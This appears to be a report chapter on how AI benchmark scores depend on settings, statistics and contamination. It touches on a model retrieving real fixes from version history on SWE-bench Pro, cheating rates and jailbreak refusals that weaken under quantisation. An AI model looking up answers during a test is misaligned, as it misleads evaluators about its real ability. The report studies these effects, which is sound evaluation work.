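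Effort can also change how a model solves a task. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the real fix in the project's version history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the extra-high score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A reader who saw only the original results could attribute gains from searching to programming skill.

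Effort labels such as "low" and "high" are not comparable between models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of prompting techniques, sets explicit budgets of 1,024 reasoning tokens for low effort, 8,192 for medium and 24,576 for high. Its logs recorded reasoning tokens from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro even when the tester had requested none. A model card should therefore give the number of tokens used as well as the effort label.

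A limit on the whole run matters too. McFadyen and colleagues measured what happened when they raised the usual limits:

| Test | Usual limit in tokens | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | about 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

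These gains include results from runs in which the models were told whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so a test with a small fixed limit can understate how much they have improved.

### Tools, scaffolds and harnesses

Tools can add knowledge that the model lacks, as Claude Fable 5.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam showed. An agent's scaffold determines which tools are available and how the model uses them.

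*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment with an even larger spread, in which the scores of five scaffolds around one model spanned 27.4 points. However, one of the scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a low score can mean that the tester connected the scaffold badly.

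Other evidence points to smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Run-to-run variation alone can be nearly as large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. But Vats and Golev's scaffolds differed up to 40-fold in tokens used per solved task, so the choice of scaffold can matter more for cost than for the score.

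Scaffolds affect rankings on some benchmarks much more than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well the rankings from different scaffolds agree, with 1 as perfect agreement. It estimates agreement at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost 0 to 0.58.

Even on a simple question-and-answer test, the score depends on how the harness extracts the answer. Harnesses for GPQA Diamond typically search the reply for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: C". If the model writes "the correct option is C" and the pattern doesn't match that wording, the harness marks a right answer wrong.

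### Providers and computers

Epoch AI divides the sources of score differences into benchmark setup and model access. Setup varies even among popular harnesses. Three of them have default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Access matters most for open-weight models, because many companies sell access to the same model.

To measure how far test settings move a score, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. Some providers returned empty or shortened replies, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, the effort setting for gpt-oss was lost, so all three effort levels performed the same. If an error persisted after three retries, Epoch AI counted the answer as wrong. It usually resolves errors before publishing, so the experiment shows what a less careful tester might report.

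The memory and processing power available to an agent can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of these resources. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with the tightest cap. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it also let the agent use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

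Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. They now treat any change in resources as a new version of the benchmark, which requires new runs.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model.

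Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that OpenAI's higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. In a statement quoted by BusinessGhana, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or different problems. The November 2024 version of the test had 180 problems, and the version Epoch AI used had 290.

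The model may have changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed. If OpenAI had listed the model version, token budget, scaffold and problem set beside the 25% score, readers could have seen that the score did not describe the product they would get.

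### Safety scores depend on settings too

In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 60 jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT to small models trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. The share of answers that Llama Guard graded safe rose as the reasoning length increased from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

The researchers also stored the models' weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. With 4-bit weights and 512 tokens of reasoning, the share of safe answers fell from 40% to 10%, or from 24 to 6 of the 60 prompts. Even with so few prompts, that drop is too large to plausibly be chance. With 8-bit weights, the share fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points. A developer that tests refusals at high effort and full precision therefore shouldn't assume that the results hold for a cheaper version.

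The scaffold can also affect safety scores. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests how well four models follow rules of conduct for banks. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a scaffold with a reviewer, which put it first of the four. When it could reach the policy only through search, it scored 82.1% and came last. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score did not clearly change between scaffolds. The models' confidence intervals overlap, so the change in Qwen's score is better supported than the change in ranking.

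The format of a question can hide a rise in a dangerous capability. OpenAI's card for o3 includes a single-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended format, in which the model must pick every right answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

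Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form was already saturated for these models. A reader of the card would have seen no progress in virology, although scores on the harder form rose by 9 points. The virologists' average of 22.1% comes from the harder form, so it isn't comparable with the models' 59%.

### Elicitation and dangerous capabilities

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. A tester might rewrite an unclear instruction, raise the token limit, add a tool or switch off safeguards that cause refusals. Poor elicitation on a performance benchmark makes the developer's product look worse, so the developer has a good reason to find the problem. But on a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look safer, and the developer has less reason to question a low score, particularly if a high one would delay the release.

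Test settings can change a score greatly. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a test of finding software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 3.3% of 60 attempts at medium effort without feedback, and in 38.3% at high effort with feedback. A tester who tried only the first settings would conclude that the model had almost no ability to find vulnerabilities.

Testers also cannot assume that they have found a model's maximum score. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten models tested on them were still improving at that limit. These scores are best read as lower bounds on what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Results at small token budgets are still useful because many attackers have little money.

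Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if the tester tunes the prompt on the same questions used for the final score. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper recommends exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final test. It calls these shares a rule of thumb. They don't suit short tests such as the 30-question AIME, which would have only six to nine questions left for the final score.

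A low score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to interpret unless the model card specifies the exact model version and the active safeguards. An early version may lack abilities gained in later training, and refusals may have lowered the score if safeguards were on. Even on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary performance test, refusals and exceeded token limits account for most of the remaining errors. Results with safeguards on show what a typical user can get from the product, while results with them off show what an attacker might get by bypassing them.

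### The same settings or the best settings?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers should always grade every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. Testers who want to find out what a model can do will learn little from a prompt that suits it badly.

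Identical settings make a comparison easier to reproduce. They also stop a developer from tuning its own model for weeks and then running rivals with default settings. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks optimising for the benchmark itself. It considers a standard scaffold good enough for most model comparisons, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of what AI can do.

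But identical settings can still favour one model. A shared prompt may resemble one model's training more than another's, and "high" effort may allow one model far more tokens than another. Some agent products set the effort themselves, which is one reason Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by combination of model and agent. As a compromise, Hochlehnert and colleagues propose tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across all tasks.

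A model card's comparison table is fairest when every model gets the same items, graders, tools and token budget, and when agent tests are repeated in more than one scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing scores over a range of budgets, which also shows whether a model leads only at larger budgets. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more informative when they use the best settings found for each model, even if this makes the scores harder to compare. Refusal tests should use the settings customers get, including the lowest effort level and any compressed version of the model on sale.

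## How much of a score is chance?

Even with every setting fixed, a benchmark score depends partly on luck. The benchmark's makers could have written other questions, some easier for the model and some harder. The model could also have given a different answer to the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper on statistical methods, separates the two. If a model answers each of n items once, the variance of its score (the square of the standard deviation) is

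Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's chance of getting an item right. This chance differs from item to item, so Var(x) measures luck in the choice of items. The term σ² is the variance of the model's answers to a single item, and E[σ²] is its average over all items.

### The standard error of a score

When the model answers each item once and every answer is right or wrong, one formula covers both kinds of luck. For a share p correct on n independent items, the standard error is

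SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that solves 24 of 30 AIME problems scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7.3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 66% to 94%. If a tester repeated the test many times with fresh problems, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true accuracy.

| Test | Items | Example score | Standard error | 95% interval |
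|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 80% | 7.3 points | ± 14.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 85% | 2.5 points | ± 5.0 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 41% | 3.2 points | ± 6.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74% | 0.9 points | ± 1.7 |

A two-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to four questions, well within the interval.

The formula works poorly on short tests. If a model solves all 30 AIME problems, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, as if the model could never fail. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that, with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval runs from 63% to 90% for 24 correct answers out of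 30, and from 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

### What repeated runs can reduce

If the model answers each item K times and the tester averages the results, the variance becomes

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Collecting more answers per item shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. On a 30-item test, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one answer per item and 6.5 with four. It cannot fall below 5.3 points however many answers the tester collects, so reducing it further requires more items.

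Testers can easily overstate how much repeated runs improve precision. Suppose a model answers 30 problems 64 times each and always solves the same 24. A tester who treats all 1,920 answers as independent gets a standard error of 0.9 points. But the extra runs added no information about other problems, so the correct figure is still 7.3 points. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each problem first, then calculating the standard error across the 30 averages.

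The spread of scores between runs is also a poor substitute, because every run uses the same items. In the example above, the spread would be zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals only on this spread.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem either. A model that had a 60% chance of picking the right option may then pick it every time, and one that had a 40% chance may never pick it. In Miller's true-or-false example, a temperature of zero removes the variation between answers but triples the variation between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. In practice, some variation between answers remains, because servers process requests in changing batches, which affects how they round numbers. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times at temperature zero on SWE-bench Verified, and its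 scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

### Items that share a source

The standard error formula assumes independent items, but many benchmarks have several questions about one text or several bugs from one program. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of its questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If the model tends to pass or fail items in a group together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one.

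In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much more scores vary when the problems come from fewer sources. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small open model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

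Clustering matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. The standard deviation of the score on 40 tasks was 7.1 points when Qiu drew them at random and 9.0 when they came from two repositories. The number of groups is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of items, but the size of the correction has to be estimated from data.

### Comparing two models on the same items

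Readers often check whether two confidence intervals overlap and, if they do, conclude that the models may be equally good. That check is too strict when both models took the same test. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions once each:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

Model A scores 80%, with an interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. Model B scores 76%, with an interval from 72.3% to 79.7%. These intervals overlap, and the interval for the difference between the scores also includes zero. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the 4-point difference is √(1.79² + 1.91²) = 2.6 points, which gives an interval from −1.1 to 9.1 points.

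But the models agreed on 460 questions, and those questions favour neither model. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question: +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is 40/500 − 0.04² = 0.0784, so

SE_paired = √(0.0784 / 500) ≈ 1.25 points

The interval for the difference now runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. A is very probably better than B on questions of this kind.

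Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Averaging repeated answers helps further. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when single answers are compared without pairing. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Across the benchmarks Wang examined, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. All of these benchmarks test correctness, so the pattern may not hold for safety tests.

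A tester can also calculate in advance whether a benchmark is long enough to detect a given difference between two models. Under Miller's assumptions about difficulty and agreement between models, a 198-item test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per item, or 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a three-point difference would take almost 1,000 items even if each model always gave the same answer to the same item.

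A paired comparison requires each model's result on every item. A developer that copies a rival's score from the rival's model card doesn't have those results, and neither does a reader who sees only totals. Paired tests also produce false alarms. If a card compares two equally good models on 30 benchmarks at the 5% significance level, one or two differences will probably look significant.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

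Whether the error bar should include luck in the choice of items depends on what the score is meant to describe. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

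A model that always solves the same 24 of 30 problems has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, but its generalised accuracy could plausibly be 65% or 90%. Intervals that cover only run-to-run variation, like those Wang criticises, can be right for benchmark accuracy but are too narrow for a claim about programming ability in general.

Keller and colleagues also propose a method of estimating generalised accuracy, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). A GLMM estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together, from all the answers at once. In its simplest form, it is

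ln( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = βⱼ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, σᵤ²)

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that model j answers item i correctly, βⱼ is the model's ability, and uᵢ is how easy the item is. The second part of the equation is the assumption that item easiness follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σᵤ². A model with β = 2 has an 88% chance on an average item (u = 0) and a 50% chance on a hard one (u = −2). Generalised accuracy is the average over the whole curve. With σᵤ = 2, it is about 78%, lower than the 88% for an average item because hard items cost the model more than easy ones gain it.

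The researchers tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, the GLMM's accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but its intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower. The ordinary standard error gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

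The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", they answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. In "Formal Fallacies", the questions differed less in difficulty, and the models were more likely to change their answers when asked again.

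The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple equation above treats an item as equally easy for every model of the same ability, which would be wrong if one developer had trained its model heavily on chemistry. Wang cites two studies in which item response theory, a closely related method, worked poorly for language models. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions, but adds that they offer some ways to check them. For example, *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) fitted a more elaborate GLMM to the decisions of AI judges, then tested its predictions on 100 new batches of decisions. The GLMM's 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 quantities checked.

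Changing the statistical method can greatly affect how strong a result appears. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers. For one difference in correctness, a paired test gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, while a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave one below 0.001. The researchers attribute the lower value to the GLMM's greater statistical power. A model card that reports only the second figure should include the assumptions behind it.

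A more basic objection to both Miller's method and NIST's is that benchmark items are rarely a random sample of anything. A review of 445 papers on benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning items that were easy to obtain. Humanity's Last Exam left out questions that earlier models could answer, so its generalised accuracy describes other questions that would have passed the same filter, not expert questions in general. Adding more items does not correct a biased selection, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers cannot detect one from the graded items alone. A confidence interval is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in a score.

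### Zero failures in 300 trials

For safety tests, the most important result is often a failure that never appeared. Suppose a model handles 300 harmful requests without a single failure. The ordinary formula gives a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. But if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

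p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. (A two-sided exact interval is a little wider, with an upper end of 1.2%.) At a rate of 1%, a service that received a million similar requests would produce 10,000 failures. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

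The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 requests with ten replies each, and the model treats a given request the same way every time, the developer has only 30 independent results and the upper limit is about 10%. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who search for the requests most likely to succeed instead of drawing them at random.

Small counts also make it hard to compare models. Suppose the old model fails three times and the new one never fails, in 300 trials each. If both have the same true failure rate, the chance that all three failures would come from the same model is about one in four. A model card should therefore give the number of failures and trials, not just a percentage.

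### Agents that succeed only some of the time

As with Gray Swan's cheating rates, an average may not show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or unpredictably on any of them. An agent with a 60% success rate may always complete the same 60 tasks out of 100, or have a 60% chance of completing each one. In the second case, it would complete only about 8% of the tasks five times in a row.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, an open programming model, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Its pass@1 was 34.4%. Reporting an agent's best run makes this inconsistency harder to see. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office software, Claude Opus and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run on an expense task, but Qwen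 did not repeat that result in its other runs.

Researchers at Princeton University studied the problem across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave the models 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times and also tried reworded instructions, tool failures and changes in data formats. Their measure of outcome consistency is

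C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability also includes robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, clearly improved.

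The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues is limited. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a set of 26 tasks leaves a lot to chance. Their consistency score can also be too high with only five runs per task, because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task should score 0.04, but with five runs it would score about 0.23 on average. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

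Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that an agent that never fails would be reliable anyway, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

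The researchers keep safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look good. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. They multiply the violation rate by the average severity, counting minor violations as 0.25 and severe ones as 1, and subtract the result from one. An agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one with minor violations in 4%. A list of violations by severity would show the difference.

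Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing, asks evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of each task, the worst outcomes, and the distribution of failure severity. It also recommends that evaluators not present a single run as proof of reliable capability, and that they state whether a person will check the agent's work. It argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a useful assistant but inadequate when nobody reviews what it does.

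## When does a score fail to measure what its name says?

A model can score 90% on a programming benchmark because it programs well, because it saw the solutions in training, or because it found the answer file during the test. Running the benchmark more times narrows the confidence interval but doesn't show which of these happened, since a model that has memorised an answer gives it reliably.

### How test questions get into training data

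Contamination can be accidental, because developers train models on text and code from the public web, where old exam papers and their solutions are easy to find. Bean, Kearns and colleagues warn in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that memorising part of an answer, or closely related material, can also undermine a result. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench come from public code repositories, so a model may have been trained on the original fix and the release notes that describe it.

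A developer can also contaminate a score without training on any test item. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best AIME score, part of that score is luck with those 30 questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) counts this kind of selection as contamination.

Researchers mainly use three checks:

- They compare scores on items published before and after the model's training data ends. A drop on the newer items suggests memorisation, provided that both groups are equally hard.
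- They alter the items, for instance by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem. A model that only remembers the old answer will fail. One that has memorised the method will still pass, so this check can miss contamination.
- They show the model part of an item and ask for the rest.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check of the third kind. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original repair and the tests, and used it to question three other models over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail their replies contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

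GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for one bug, including the class and method names, when given a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

A successful completion is strong evidence that the model has seen the item, because a model is very unlikely to guess a comment word for word. A failed completion is little evidence that the item is new to the model, which may remember enough of a solution to reach it without being able to recite it. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. It published examples of contamination, but no estimate of how many points contamination added to each score.

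### MathArena and AIME 2024

MathArena tests models on new mathematics competitions. When a competition ends, Balunovic and colleagues copy the problems, check them for typing errors and run the models within hours or a few days. Each model answers every problem four times at the settings its developer recommends. A program compares the answers with the official ones, a language model checks them again, and people examine any disagreement. The leaderboard marks models released after the competition, because they could have trained on its problems.

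The 2025 paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. To look for contamination, the researchers compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One exam might be easier than the other, so they used students' results to adjust for difficulty. Without contamination, a model whose 2025 score would have put it in the top 1% of students should have a 2024 score close to that of the top 1% in 2024.

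Many models did better than that on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early open reasoning model, did better by about 40. The gap between the years was much smaller on the less prominent HMMT.

For a single model, a 10-point excess could be chance, because at 80% accuracy the difference between two 30-question scores has a standard error of about 10 points. A 40-point excess is much too large to be chance. The contrast with HMMT makes contamination the most likely explanation for the general pattern as well, although students and models may find different problems hard.

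New competition problems are not always original. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool and found that eight of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 and one on HMMT 2025 were similar to problems already online. Most were easy and did not affect the overall results.

### Fresh, private and blind test data

Evaluators can keep test items out of training data in three ways. They can use fresh items once and then publish them, keep a private set and reuse it for years, or run a blind test, in which an independent evaluator grades models on data that no developer has seen.

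| Test data | Who can check the items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Anyone, after the test | Few items, and scores from different years are hard to compare |
| Private | The benchmark's makers and anyone they admit | Errors and special access can stay hidden |
| Blind | The evaluator | Readers have to trust the evaluator |

Fresh competition problems are a cheap source of test questions. MathArena's experiments cost about $2,000 in model usage, while Humanity's Last Exam offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions. But few suitable competitions are held each year, and Balunovic and colleagues expected final-answer competitions to become saturated as early as 2026.

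Because FrontierMath's problems were kept private, OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access to them as OpenAI, and outsiders could not look for the errors that Epoch AI later corrected. A private set also becomes less private with use, because testing a model through its developer's service sends the questions to that developer's servers.

In July 2026 NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). As a government institute, NIST has no model to sell, which removes one reason for distrust. Its questions could still be bad, so it would help readers to see sample items and, once a set is retired, the whole set.

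To judge contamination, a reader needs the model's training data cut-off date, the dates of the test items, and separate scores for items from before and after the cut-off. The developer should also describe any contamination checks and their results, and disclose whether it used the benchmark to choose between model versions. For a private test set, the card should list everyone who has had access.

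### Faulty items and the end of SWE-bench Verified

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagramming tool read the type hints in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another task, the description covers only one bug, but the tests check three related ones because the original programmer fixed them all at once.

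OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and 500 remained. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

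OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. The audit was also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong code, because tasks with such tests would tend to look easy.

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI completed its audit, and Claude Mythos 5 later reached 95.5%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, Mythos 5 passed about 60 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may be fair, because a good programmer can sometimes guess a function's name from the style of a project. A model can also pass by memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning trace included the software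 version that first had a parameter the task didn't state.

OpenAI therefore concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had seen it in training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim.

Difficult tests often have high error rates, as the corrections to FrontierMath and CritPt showed. Selecting for difficulty can make the problem worse. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, discarded questions that leading models got right. This kind of filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

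Correcting a benchmark can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and its developer then finds faults in ten of the tasks the model failed. Dropping those ten raises its score from 80% to 89%, while a rival tested on all 100 tasks gets no such increase. The model card should give the benchmark version, the number of tasks removed or corrected, and the scores before and after. It should also state who reviewed the tasks, whether they had seen the model's results, and whether the same changes apply to every model in the table.

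### A review of 445 benchmarks

A benchmark can have clean data and correct answers and still measure something other than its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark measures the ability or behaviour it is said to measure. For example, a perfect score on addition problems is good evidence that a model can add but weak evidence that it can reason.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how the makers of academic benchmarks deal with this problem. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure, which task and metric it used, and what its makers claimed.

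Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to measure, but about half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

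The researchers make eight recommendations. They illustrate them with GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems that its makers describe as a probe of "informal reasoning":

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clearly defined, but combines reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic also affects the score; the makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
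| Choose representative items | Varied questions, checked by people, but no reworded versions |
| Explain any reused data | All questions were new |
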